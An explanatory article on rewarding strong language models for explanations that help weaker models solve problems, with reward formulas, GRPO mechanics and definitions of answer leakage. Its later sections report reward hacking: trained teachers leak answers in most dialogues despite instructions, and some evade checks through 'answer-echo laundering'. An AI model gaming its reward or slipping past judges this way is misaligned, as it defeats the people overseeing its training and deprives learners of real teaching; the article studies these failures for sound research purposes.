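# Rewarding a strong model for explanations that help a weak model solve problems, and guarding against answer leakage

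## What does it mean to reward a model for helping a weaker one?

One way to train a strong language model to explain problems better is to reward it when its explanations help a weaker model solve them. The weaker model reads an explanation and tries the problem, and the more often it succeeds, the higher the strong model's reward. Researchers have used versions of this idea to train tutors, produce training data and make the work of capable systems easier to check. However, the most reliable way for the strong model to earn a high reward is to include the answer in its explanation.

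Take a small algebra problem: if x + 1/x = 5, what is x² + 1/x²? The answer is 23. Suppose a weak model gets it right in 2 of 10 attempts. In the other eight it sets out to find x itself, arrives at (5 ± √21)/2 and gets lost among the square roots. A stronger model could offer it any of these:

- "Try squaring both sides of the equation you have."
- "Squaring both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² = 25."
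- "The answer is 23."

The teacher is the model that writes the text, and the student is the model that reads it and then attempts the problem. A hint is a short text that helps with part of a problem without finishing it, such as the advice to square both sides. An explanation is longer and sets out the reasoning that leads to the solution; it could include the squared equation as one line. Answer leakage occurs when the text gives the answer, as the bare "23" does, or leaves so little to do that the student need not solve the problem. The squared equation is a borderline case because only a subtraction remains.

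The student's solve rate, the share of its attempts that are correct, starts at 0.2. Say it rises to 0.6 with the advice, 0.9 with the squared equation and 1.0 with the answer, "23". The learning gain is the solve rate after the help minus the solve rate before it, so the gains are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. By this measure, giving the answer is the best teaching of the three.

### How a model learns from a score

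A language model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same model can attempt one problem ten times and write ten different solutions. One complete attempt or dialogue is called a rollout.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token of a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here −44.6). A log probability closer to zero means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Researchers can use this to gauge a student without counting correct attempts,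 by computing the log probability that the student assigns to the known solution when given the teacher's text.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number as its reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics, a program can supply the reward by checking the model's final answer against a known answer, returning 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the update into two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make a given output more likely. The second is a score for how good that output was. A positive score raises the output's probability, and a negative score lowers it.

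A raw reward is a poor score because 0.6 is excellent on a hard problem and mediocre on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, corrects for this by sampling several rollouts for the same problem and using their average reward as the baseline. Each rollout's score, or advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the three texts above form one group, with the student's solve rates as rewards. The average is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the advantages are −1.4 for the advice, +0.4 for the squared equation and +1.0 for the answer. The update then makes the advice less likely, even though the advice tripled the student's solve rate, because the other two texts earned higher rewards.

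If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often a group has mixed rewards when each reward is either 0 or 1. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 89% of groups of ten rollouts will contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, fewer than 10% will. Most groups therefore give no training signal on the problems the model most needs to learn from, which is one reason to use hints.

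Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, such as two models' predictions for the next token. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows when one gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the other. It is not symmetric, so the order of comparison matters. Training algorithms usually use it to keep a model close to a frozen copy of its earlier self, penalizing the model for drifting too far. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now omit this penalty. KL divergence can also compare a teacher's predictions with a student's, which shows where an explanation takes a step that the student would have been unlikely to take alone.

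### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, built the loop for a mathematics tutor. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion. They kept only problems that the student solved in between 1% and 60% of 64 attempts, so that it had room to improve and some chance of success.

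1. **The teacher writes.** Teacher and student hold a dialogue of at most 16 turns about one problem. In half of the dialogues the student opens with an attempt of its own, and in the other half the teacher speaks first. The researchers run eight separate dialogues for each problem.
2. **The student attempts the problem.** After each dialogue the student writes several final answers, with the whole conversation still in its context, the text that a model can see while it writes.
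3. **A program scores the attempts.** It compares each answer with the known one, and the share that match is the solve rate. Judge models, language models that read the dialogue and decide whether the teaching was acceptable, can lower the reward.
4. **GRPO updates the teacher.** It compares the eight dialogues and raises or lowers the probability of what the teacher wrote in each. It skips the student's turns, and the student itself never changes.

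The whole dialogue gets a single score, so if the teacher asks one excellent question and then five useless ones, all six get the same credit. Distinguishing the excellent question from the useless ones requires comparing many dialogues.

"Learning" is a slightly odd word for what happens to the student here. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) explains that a frozen student has no lasting memory for the teacher to improve, so the teacher can only change what the dialogue enables the student to do. If the context is cleared, the student in the algebra example is back at 2 in 10. The student is like someone working with the lesson notes open, so its gain depends a good deal on which parts of the lesson stay in its context during the test.

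A frozen student still has advantages. Macina and colleagues don't instruct theirs to act confused, so its mistakes are real. They also measure its solve rate before any dialogue, so the teacher cannot inflate the gain by making the student look worse at the start.

### What the help is for

Most work on this loop aims at tutoring people, so the model student stands in for a human learner who will later face problems without the tutor. Macina and colleagues take their title from a trade-off that Koedinger and Aleven described in 2007. Learners get stuck if they have too little help, but they learn nothing if the tutor does the work for them. When the goal is tutoring, revealing the answer is a failure even if the student then scores well.

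Researchers still disagree about what counts as revealing the answer. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a teacher that prepares a solution in private, tutors a student, and is then rewarded for how much the student improves on a test. They block any message that discloses the final answer but allow worked steps, arguing that a broad definition of leakage may punish legitimate guidance. Macina and colleagues also fail a tutor that leaves the student only trivial work. The squared equation in the algebra example would pass under *Sherpa*'s rule but quite possibly fail under theirs.

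Showing the answer can be acceptable when explanations are meant as training material for other models. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give their teacher both the problem and its solution and train it to write the reasoning that connects them. Other models then train on those explanations. The researchers attach the solution to the end of each explanation, so there would be no point in hiding it. They guard against explanations that merely repeat the solution, because a model trained on them doesn't learn a method it can use on other problems.

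Xia and colleagues also produce training material, but they treat a visible answer as a serious fault, while Cetin and colleagues can tolerate one. In Xia and colleagues' method, the teacher writes hints for problems that the student failed on every attempt. The student tries again with the hint and trains on the results, but it has no hint at test time. If the hint did the hard part, the student has practised using hints rather than solving problems without them. Xia and colleagues therefore reject any hint that contains the final answer or a key intermediate computation, which is a stricter rule than *Sherpa*'s. They contrast a hint that suggests factoring an expression with one that writes out the factors.

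The remaining purpose comes from AI safety. People may need to check the work of systems that are better than they are at the task, and that work can become hard to follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes rewarding a strong model for correct solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, also rates as correct. "Legibility" here means how easily a reader can follow and check a solution. In one of OpenAI's examples, a word problem about the age of a girl's father, the solution works through the ages one by one and ends with "Answer: 45". The solution can state the answer because the verifier has to judge it. The concern is that the verifier might accept a wrong solution.

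Other designs for the same purpose give the weak model a different task. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a "translator" model to rewrite another model's solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. They penalize the translator if its final answer differs from the original solution's. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, have a strong and a weak model write a solution together, with control switching between them at random. The strong model does well only if the weak model can continue from what it writes without ruining the solution.

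In this kind of oversight research, the weak model stands in for humans. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* states this assumption for the related problem of training a strong model under a weak one's supervision, where the strong model represents systems much smarter than humans. The reward doesn't guarantee that a text that suits a small language model will also suit a person, so this has to be tested.

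*Are two potentially simple techniques an example of Mencken*, a LessWrong post, combines oversight with tutoring. It proposes training a strong model by how much its feedback improves a weaker model's solution, in the hope that the strong model learns to help instead of flatter. To detect too much help, the author suggests giving the same help to a third, still weaker model. If that model also succeeds, the help has oversimplified the problem. For example, a model that cannot square x + 1/x can still copy the answer "23" if the help contains it. The post reports no experiment, but it shows that answer leakage can also be a fault in alignment work when the weak model's task is to solve the problem rather than check a solution.

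### A strong teacher can be a small one

In OpenAI's experiment, the strong model is the bigger one. In other work, the strong model's advantage often comes from extra training or from seeing the solution.

| Work | Teacher | Student or other weak model | What gives the teacher its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | large GPT-4-family model | small GPT-4-family model | about 1,000 times the pretraining compute |
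| Xu and colleagues | 8B | 1.7B | size, and a solution it drafts beforehand |
| Macina and colleagues | 4B to 27B | 8B | its own problem-solving ability |
| West and colleagues | 7B | 7B | extra training on the task (39% correct against 24%) |
| Xia and colleagues | 4B | 3B and 7B | sees the reference solution and a failed attempt |
| Cetin and colleagues | 7B | 7B, later also 32B | sees the reference solution |

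The smallest teacher that Macina and colleagues trained has half as many parameters as its student. It also belongs to a newer model family and reasons at length before it replies, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to which of the two is better at math.

Cetin and colleagues went furthest in the other direction, using explanations from their 7B teacher to train a 32B student. The student averaged 73.2% across three benchmarks in mathematics and science, against 71.5% for the same base model trained on an earlier dataset of the same size, built from the cleaned-up reasoning of far larger models. This gap is small. On AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition that makes up a third of the average, it amounts to one problem. The gap was wider with only 1,000 training examples, at 71.4% against 65.6%. Even a tie would be remarkable for a teacher of that size. Cetin and colleagues' explanation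 is that connecting a problem to a known solution is much easier than finding the solution, so a small model can do it well.

A teacher model that is given the solution can also leak the answer simply by copying it. Macina and colleagues withhold the reference solution from their tutor, so it must solve the problem itself. This prevents it from copying the solution but means it can make mistakes, so they also fail any dialogue that contains a false statement by the tutor.

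## How is the student's success turned into a reward?

After the student reads the teacher's text and attempts the problem, researchers have four main ways to turn its results into a number that the training algorithm can use. In the formulas below, p₀ and p₁ are the student's solve rates before and after the help.

The most direct score is the solve rate after the help. If c of the student's K attempts are correct, the teacher earns:

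p₁ = c / K

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues start from this score. In the algebra example, a hint that raises the student from 0.20 to 0.60 earns a reward of 0.60, because the 0.20 baseline is not subtracted.

The learning gain removes the part that the student could already do:

p₁ − p₀

The same hint now scores 0.40. *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) uses this score, with the average of ten unaided attempts as p₀. Because the gain can be negative, it shows when a hint makes the student do worse.

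A student that starts at 0.80 can gain at most 0.20, however good the help. Macina and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The hint's reward is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50, because it closed half the gap between the student's initial score and a perfect score. The measure comes from Hake, who used it in 1998 to compare physics courses. Macina and colleagues divide by the gap only when the student improves. If the student does worse, the reward is simply the change in score.

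The fourth score is the log probability that the student assigns to the reference solution after reading the explanation. For a solution of T tokens, the average per token is:

(1/T) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | problem, explanation, earlier tokens of the solution)

Cetin and colleagues combine this average with the lowest log probability of any single token, as one part of a larger reward. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 to the four tokens of a solution, the average log probability is −0.65 and the lowest is −2.30. An explanation that raises the 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average to −0.25 and the lowest to −0.69. The lowest value rises more because it depends only on the token the student had trouble with, while the average includes the three tokens that didn't change.

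### Easy and hard problems

The formulas disagree about where help is most valuable.

| Problem | Before | After | Solve rate | Gain | Gain ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The solve rate is highest on the easy problem, where the help did least. The gain is largest on the medium problem, and dividing each gain by the room left for improvement gives the medium and easy problems the same reward. Macina and colleagues chose this division so that gains on hard and easy problems would count equally, but it gives equal rewards for closing equal shares of the gap to a perfect solve rate. A rise of 0.10 therefore earns 0.50 for a student that starts at 0.80 and only 0.11 for one that starts at 0.05.

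Log probability is most useful on very hard problems. Suppose an explanation raises the student's chance of writing the reference solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Sixteen attempts would probably contain no success with or without the explanation, so the other scores would all be zero, but the log probability of the whole solution rises by 4.6. On easy problems the score can rise only a little, since the student already assigns most tokens a probability close to 1. It also gives no credit for solving the problem in a different way, and it requires access to the student's probabilities. Ge and colleagues designed their method for closed-source students, where a developer may see only the text.

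### When the formulas give the same training signal

In GRPO, it often makes no difference whether the reward is the solve rate, the gain or the divided gain. Every rollout in a group concerns the same problem, so p₀ is the same for all of them. Subtracting p₀ shifts every reward by the same amount, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's average. Dividing by 1 − p₀ scales every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each of the three texts in the algebra example therefore gets the same advantage whether the rewards are the solve rates (0.6, 0.9 and 1.0), the gains (0.4, 0.7 and 0.8) or the divided gains (0.5, 0.875 and 1.0).

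Xu and colleagues also point out that, with or without GRPO, the teacher cannot affect a frozen student's prior solve rate, so the teacher that maximizes the expected gain also maximizes the expected solve rate. Rewarding gains instead of solve rates therefore does not discourage a teacher from stating the answer.

The choice of formula matters once the reward includes other terms. Macina and colleagues give a fixed −0.2 to any dialogue that fails a gate, a pass-or-fail condition such as not handing over the solution. On a problem with a prior of 0.80, the best possible lesson has a plain gain of only 0.20, so this penalty would be much larger than the difference between a good lesson and a mediocre one. After the division, the best lesson earns 1. They also discount the reward for long lessons, but only when the gain is positive. Each turn can contain up to 150 visible tokens and 512 tokens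 of private reasoning before the discount begins. If every turn had 300 visible tokens, the 0.50 from the worked example would fall to 0.25.

Subtracting the prior also matters in Xu and colleagues' algorithm, which assigns zero to each blocked message and the whole dialogue's gain to each accepted one. If a dialogue leaves the student worse off, its accepted messages score below blocked ones. This couldn't happen with raw solve rates because they are never negative.

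Dividing only the positive gains gives useless dialogues a positive reward on average. If a problem has a known prior of 0.75 and the dialogue changes nothing, luck over 16 attempts moves the student's results above and below 0.75 by the same amount on average. But the formula multiplies the gains by four and leaves the losses unchanged, so the dialogue earns about +0.13 on average. At a prior of 0.20, the bonus is only 0.01. Macina and colleagues' problems have an average prior of 0.28, so the effect on their results is probably small, but it would matter in a set of easier problems.

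### How many attempts are enough?

A solve rate from a handful of attempts is an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), which is roughly its typical distance from the true rate. The table gives the errors for the worked example, assuming researchers estimate the prior from the same number of attempts.

| Score | Value | Standard error, 8 attempts | Standard error, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
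| Solve rate | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gain ÷ room | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

These errors are large compared with the differences between hints. Suppose one hint gives the student a true solve rate of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5. With 8 attempts per hint, the better hint ties or scores lower 44% of the time. With 16 attempts per hint, this falls to 35%.

Training can still work because it averages over many such comparisons, but this requires many attempts. Macina and colleagues use 16 attempts per dialogue, with 16 dialogues on each of 16 problems, so each training step takes 4,096 attempts. Log probability avoids this noise because one pass over the reference solution computes it exactly.

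### What the teacher sees and whether the student changes

A teacher that is given the reference solution can help with problems it could not solve itself. Without that solution, researchers must discard those problems. Xu and colleagues kept only problems that their teacher had enough knowledge to teach and that the student could not already solve, which left 759 for training. Their teacher keeps its own draft solution in view throughout the lesson, because small teachers otherwise tend to drift as the dialogue grows.

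Most of these methods freeze the student, but Xia and colleagues train theirs on its hinted attempts while the teacher is still learning. The prior then goes out of date. A hint that once earned 0.40 may later earn nothing because the student no longer needs it, so it has to be scored again. A frozen student gives a stable score, but the teacher may specialize in that one model's mistakes. Macina and colleagues warn of this risk in their own work and recommend training with a varied group of students.

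### A student that can use the help

The student must need help but be able to use it. If it cannot expand (x + 1/x)², the advice to square both sides earns the teacher no reward, while giving the answer still earns full reward. A very weak student therefore increases the teacher's incentive to leak answers. If the student always succeeds, the teacher can't learn which explanations help because they all get the same score.

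Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to criticize another model's code. They point out that under GRPO, problems that are too easy or too hard automatically have no effect on training. The computation spent on those problems is wasted.

Before training, they also paired critics and program writers of three sizes. Criticism from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the success of a writer of the same size by 50% in relative terms, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter writer by 11%. The smaller writer may have been too weak to use good advice. However, all the changes in its success are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the drop came from a single problem.

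Ge and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement, using a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher to write instructions for a 7-billion-parameter student. Before training, the teacher's instructions did not improve the student's results. Even instructions from GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, slightly lowered the results on a set of grade-school word problems. After training, the small teacher's instructions beat ordinary prompting in nearly every comparison. A model that is good at a task evidently does not always help another model do it, and a weaker model can learn to help a stronger one.

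### One student or several?

An early attempt to fit explanations to a particular student came from Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* They did not train the teacher. Instead, they put examples of the student's earlier work in its prompt. They defined the utility of an explanation as a difference in confidence, where confidence is the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer:

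utility = confidence with the teacher's explanation − confidence with the student's own explanation

The teacher could explain only a limited share of the questions, so it estimated where its explanations would help most. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explaining the most promising 20% raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. When the teacher did not have the correct answers and relied on its own, the improvement was at most 2 points. The student's accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions and fell to 63% when it explained them all, because some of its explanations were wrong.

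Saha and colleagues then tested whether the teacher could adapt its explanations to the student. They prompted it with human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, and compared it with a teacher prompted with randomly selected human explanations. The personalized explanations raised accuracy by about 2 points when the teacher explained 20% of the questions. With a much larger teacher, the difference was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). These results are weak evidence that prompting alone can fit explanations to a student.

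Xu and colleagues instead train the teacher on a mixed group of students. They found that prompting a model to prefer different kinds of teaching produced little real variety, since students did not clearly do better when the teaching matched the preference they were given. They therefore use a single student model with a filter in front of it. For each type of student, the filter passes only messages that suit that type's preference, such as splitting a problem into subgoals or comparing two approaches. When the filter blocks a message, the teacher receives a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan, and has to work out what to change.

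One teacher trained with four types of student, and another trained only with a student that had no preference. Across seven types of student, three of them new to both teachers, the first teacher's students averaged 69.0% and the second's averaged 52.0%. Without any teaching, the student scored 36%.

Part of the gap is to be expected, because a teacher trained only on the student with no preference never practises responding to complaints about its style. But that student also did better with the teacher trained on the mixed group, reaching 76.2% against 63.1%, and matching a preference cannot explain this difference. All the students share one model's knowledge and mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about students who know different things.

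*PEARL* (2026) uses simulated students of low, medium and high ability. Its tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points above its base model across three different student simulators, which is some evidence that it had not merely adapted to one of them. However, these scores measure the quality of the tutoring, not how often the students solved problems.

### Critics that help a model revise its work

The same kind of reward can train a critic. In Xie and colleagues' method, a frozen model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the frozen model revises it. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes all of a set of tests and 0 otherwise. RL4F (Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) had already used reinforcement learning to train a model to write feedback for repairing model outputs.

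Xie and colleagues used the same 32-billion-parameter coding model as writer and critic. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the writer solved 7.88% unaided and 8.36% with criticism from an untrained copy of itself. The critic first learned to imitate critiques the model had written with access to the test results. The success rate stayed at 8.36%, because the critic repaired more programs but also broke more. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 11.76%. After this training, the critic's advice fixed 4.73% of programs and broke 0.85%, compared with 2.30% and 1.82% for the untrained copy. After five rounds of criticism and revision, the writer solved 16.24%.

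The trained critic also helped a stronger writer, GPT-4o, raising its CodeContests result from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%), so the skill carried over only partly to a different writer.

Nothing in this method discourages the critic from dictating the corrected program, which would earn full reward. That may not matter when the aim is working code, but a tutor that did the same would have failed.

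### Choosing explanations by exam results

A student's score can also help a teacher choose among its own answers. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a teacher wrote 256 solutions to each mathematics problem. A student received each solution as a worked example and then took an exam of three similar problems with different numbers. The student took the exam three times, so each solution's score was the share of the nine answers that were correct. The researchers then added up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total.

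On 181 problems, GPT-4o got 87.84% right with a single answer and 91.71% when the researchers took its most common answer. It reached 96.69% when they used exam scores from the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose among its answers. A correct minority answer can be chosen this way if its reasoning works on the exam problems. The comparison with the most common answer is not quite even, because marking the exam requires known answers to three close variants of the problem. The method also stopped helping when the researchers replaced these variants with less similar problems.

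Ning and colleagues also tested pairs of students. When they chose the solution with the highest exam score, using two students instead of one improved the result for all three teachers, but only by about two problems out of 181. When they added up the scores, only one of the three teachers did better with two students than with its best single student. These results modestly support using several students.

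They also used these scores to train a teacher with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They chose the pairs by giving equal weight to a solution's correctness and its exam score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 29.0% to 32.2% on 500 problems, compared with 30.4% when correctness alone determined the pairs. In one pair, checking the final answer could not have separated the solutions because both were right, but the worse one was needlessly wordy and did not carry over to similar problems.

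### A weak model as a filter for hints

Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, used a weaker model to decide which hints to show to people learning Python. GPT-4 reads a learner's faulty program and writes a detailed explanation of the bug, followed by a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tries to repair the program ten times with the explanation and ten times without it. The hint passes if the explanation does not lower the number of correct repairs and meets at least one further condition:

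- at least 5 of the 10 repairs with the explanation are correct, or
- the success rate is at least 0.25 higher with the explanation than without it.

If the hint fails, GPT-4 starts again, up to three times in total. The rule passes an explanation that leaves GPT-3.5 at 6 correct repairs but fails one that raises it from 1 to 3, so it is not purely a test of learning gain.

Human experts judged whether the hints were correct, informative, easy to understand and not too detailed. For programs on basic algorithms, 82.0% of the unfiltered hints met all these standards. Filtering raised this to 94.7%, compared with 92.0% for human tutors, but left 24% of the programs without a hint. The sample had only 25 programs, so the 94.7% represents 18 good hints out of 19. Filtering also improved quality on two other sets of programs.

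Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the student made the filter worse. The filter let through hints for 92% of the programs, but only 84.8% of those hints were good. Phung and colleagues had chosen the weaker model because they expected explanations to make a clearer difference to its performance. A strong student can often repair the program whatever the explanation contains, so its success is poor evidence that the explanation was sound.

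GPT-3.5 reads the detailed explanation, including the required fix, while the learner sees only the hint. The filter therefore tests whether GPT-4 understood the bug, but not whether the hint would help someone who has not seen the fix. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the hint instead, the share of good hints fell on all three sets of programs. The explanation worked better for choosing hints, even though the experts would have marked it down as too detailed to give to the learner.

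## Why does the reward favour giving the answer away, and what does a penalty cost?

The simplest version of the training loop tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the teacher's text still in view. Suppose the teacher states an answer that is correct with probability q, and the student adopts that answer with probability c. If the student ignores it, the student succeeds at its usual rate, p₀. The expected solve rate is then:

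c × q + (1 − c) × p₀

If the teacher always states the correct answer and the student always copies it, the solve rate is 1, the highest possible. A hint that doesn't give the answer away can match that only if the student then succeeds on every attempt. Stating the answer is also easier than writing a good hint because the teacher doesn't have to work out where the student is going wrong.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' results roughly fit this formula. Before training, their teacher solved about 66% of the problems and the student about 25%. If the teacher always stated its answer and the student always copied it, the student's solve rate would rise by about 41 points. When they rewarded the teacher for the student's success without penalizing leaks, the student gained 36.2 points. The teacher gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, even though it had been instructed in its prompt never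 to reveal the answer.

The untrained teacher already leaked the answer in 29.3% of dialogues, so training did not have to discover this strategy. If those leaks were spread evenly over the problems, 94% of groups of eight dialogues would contain at least one for GRPO to reinforce. More capable models behave similarly. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models and people helped a simulated student with brain teasers. The models tended to give complete solutions, while people gave more targeted hints.

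### When the argument fails

If the test problem changes to x + 1/x = 7, the answer "23" no longer helps the student because the new answer is 47. But the student can still use a full solution to the old problem as a template, so a teacher may still gain by doing all the student's work.

Hiding the teacher's messages during the test also makes "23" useless unless the student has written it down. Macina and colleagues saw teachers get around this during development by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, and named the tactic "answer-echo laundering".

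The student may also not copy a leaked answer. On UniADILR, a set of logical reasoning problems, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that hints pointing to the correct answer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's solve rate from about 41% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 62%. If the models solved problems at their usual rate whenever they ignored a hint, they adopted the suggested answer about 70% and 42% of the time, respectively. With a student like GPT-4o, an honest hint could beat a leak by raising the solve rate above 62%. When hints came without further framing, the share of responses that acknowledged using a correct one was often below 10%, so a student's written solution doesn't reliably show whether it copied.

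The teacher may also be wrong. If it finds the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and the student finds it 25% of the time, a student that copies the teacher does worse than one working alone. A teacher that has the reference solution avoids this risk, so it has a stronger incentive to leak the answer. *SocraticPO* (2026) warns that such a teacher may give solution-specific hints even when its prompt forbids them.

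Prompted teachers can leak fairly few answers when they aren't trained on the student's success. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model found leaks in at most 5% of teachers' replies, and in fewer when the teachers could not see the answer or solution. But at 5% per reply, a lesson with eight independent replies would have a 34% chance of containing at least one leak.

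### Kinds of leak

A teacher can give away an answer without stating it. The first four examples below use the algebra problem, whose answer is 23.

| Kind of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer verbatim | "The answer is 23." |
| A paraphrase | "It's one short of two dozen." |
| Trivial arithmetic left over | "So what is 25 − 2?" |
| Wrong options ruled out (choices: 23, 25, 27) | "25 ignores the middle term, and 27 adds it instead of subtracting it." |
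| A verdict implied by wording (problem: is 91 prime?) | "Which factor of 91 did you miss?" |

A search for "23" would catch only the first two-digit giveaway and, if the teacher repeats it, the list of choices. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutoring models, also counts equivalent forms of the answer as leaks, such as "20 + 4" when the answer is 24. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that teachers trained with low penalties often used fragments such as "2+3=?" as well as stating solutions outright. Macina and colleagues' judge treats a question that contains the answer, or carries out the key step, as if the teacher had stated it. *PEARL* counts a hint as a partial leak if it offers candidate answers that the student only has to verify.

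A student that can do simple arithmetic benefits almost equally from "23" and "25 − 2". If a training penalty applies to only one of them, the teacher can earn the full reward by giving the other.

### Where a worked step becomes a leak

Every useful hint narrows the student's search, so the definition of a leak needs a further criterion. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) counts a hint as a leak if it gives the answer, carries out the decisive calculation, or means the learner no longer constructs the key step. Kadir's system sets one of five levels of disclosure for each turn, from asking for the next step to presenting a worked solution, so the same sentence can be a leak in one turn and appropriate in another.

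Macina and colleagues' judge also rejects a teacher that names the key method before the student has tried anything, but it accepts the same advice after an attempt. It would reject "Try squaring both sides" at the start of a lesson, even though that hint gives away less than the other two texts in the algebra example.

*PEARL* allows direct explanation if the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck or asks for an explanation. The last exception is generous because a student who wants the answer can ask for it. By contrast, *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor that does not give more help on request. Ordinary code sets the maximum level of help from the learner's record, without reading the learner's messages, so asking for the solution cannot raise the limit.

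Proofs make the boundary harder to draw because the student already knows the conclusion. In the proof that there are infinitely many primes, the decisive idea is to suppose that a finite list contains every prime, multiply them together and add 1. A teacher that suggests this has written only one line of the proof but has left the student little to discover. Kadir's definition would count this as a leak if the learner was supposed to find that idea, but a search for a final answer would not detect it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using only problems with a single numerical answer.

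Code has no short answer either, but help with it comes in recognizable stages. Pisan divides them into eight levels. The lowest offers encouragement, a middle level describes the approach in words, the seventh gives pseudocode with the key lines blank, and the last gives the complete program. After tuning the tutor to stop leaking solutions, Pisan found that it was naming the exact bug instead. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) treats pointing to the faulty code as a leak in a level-2 hint but allows it at level 4, where suggesting a specific repair is still a leak.

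A student can't work out some details of a program, such as the function name that a set of tests expects. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) used a judge model to compare function names and signatures (their inputs and outputs) with descriptions of what the code should do. The judge rated both as similarly necessary but found that the descriptions gave away more of the solution. A teacher can therefore supply a required name without doing much of the student's work.

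### Putting a price on leaks

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried to offset the incentive with a penalty. They trained their 7B Qwen teacher with the frozen Llama student on 10,000 problems from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on 500 others. Macina and colleagues call the resulting tutor TutorRL-7B. Apart from small bonuses and penalties for format and length, its reward is:

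solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

The solve rate comes from eight attempts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judges each dialogue four times, twice for answer leakage and twice for helpfulness, which includes keeping messages short and letting the student do most of the talking. A single unfavourable verdict means the dialogue is rejected and penalised, and the penalty weight, λ, sets the size of the penalty.

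They also tested a "hard" variant, in which a rejected dialogue gets a reward of −λ regardless of the student's solve rate. If λ is 1 and a leak makes the student succeed every time, the ordinary reward is 0 and the hard reward is −1.

If the judges made no mistakes, a λ of 0.5 would reduce the reward for a successful leak to 0.5, less than the 0.6 that the teacher receives for the advice to square both sides. But on a hard problem where the best honest hint raises the student only from 0.05 to 0.25, the leak still gets a higher reward. A moderate penalty therefore discourages leaks only where honest teaching works well. With perfect judges, a λ above 1 would give every leak a lower reward than any honest lesson.

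Real judges miss some leaks and reject some honest lessons. If they reject leaks with probability d and honest lessons with probability f, the average penalty is only (d − f) × λ higher for a leak than for an honest lesson. With d = 0.6, f = 0.1 and λ = 1, the difference is 0.5. If the judges cannot distinguish one kind of leak from honest teaching, d equals f and no value of λ will discourage that leak.

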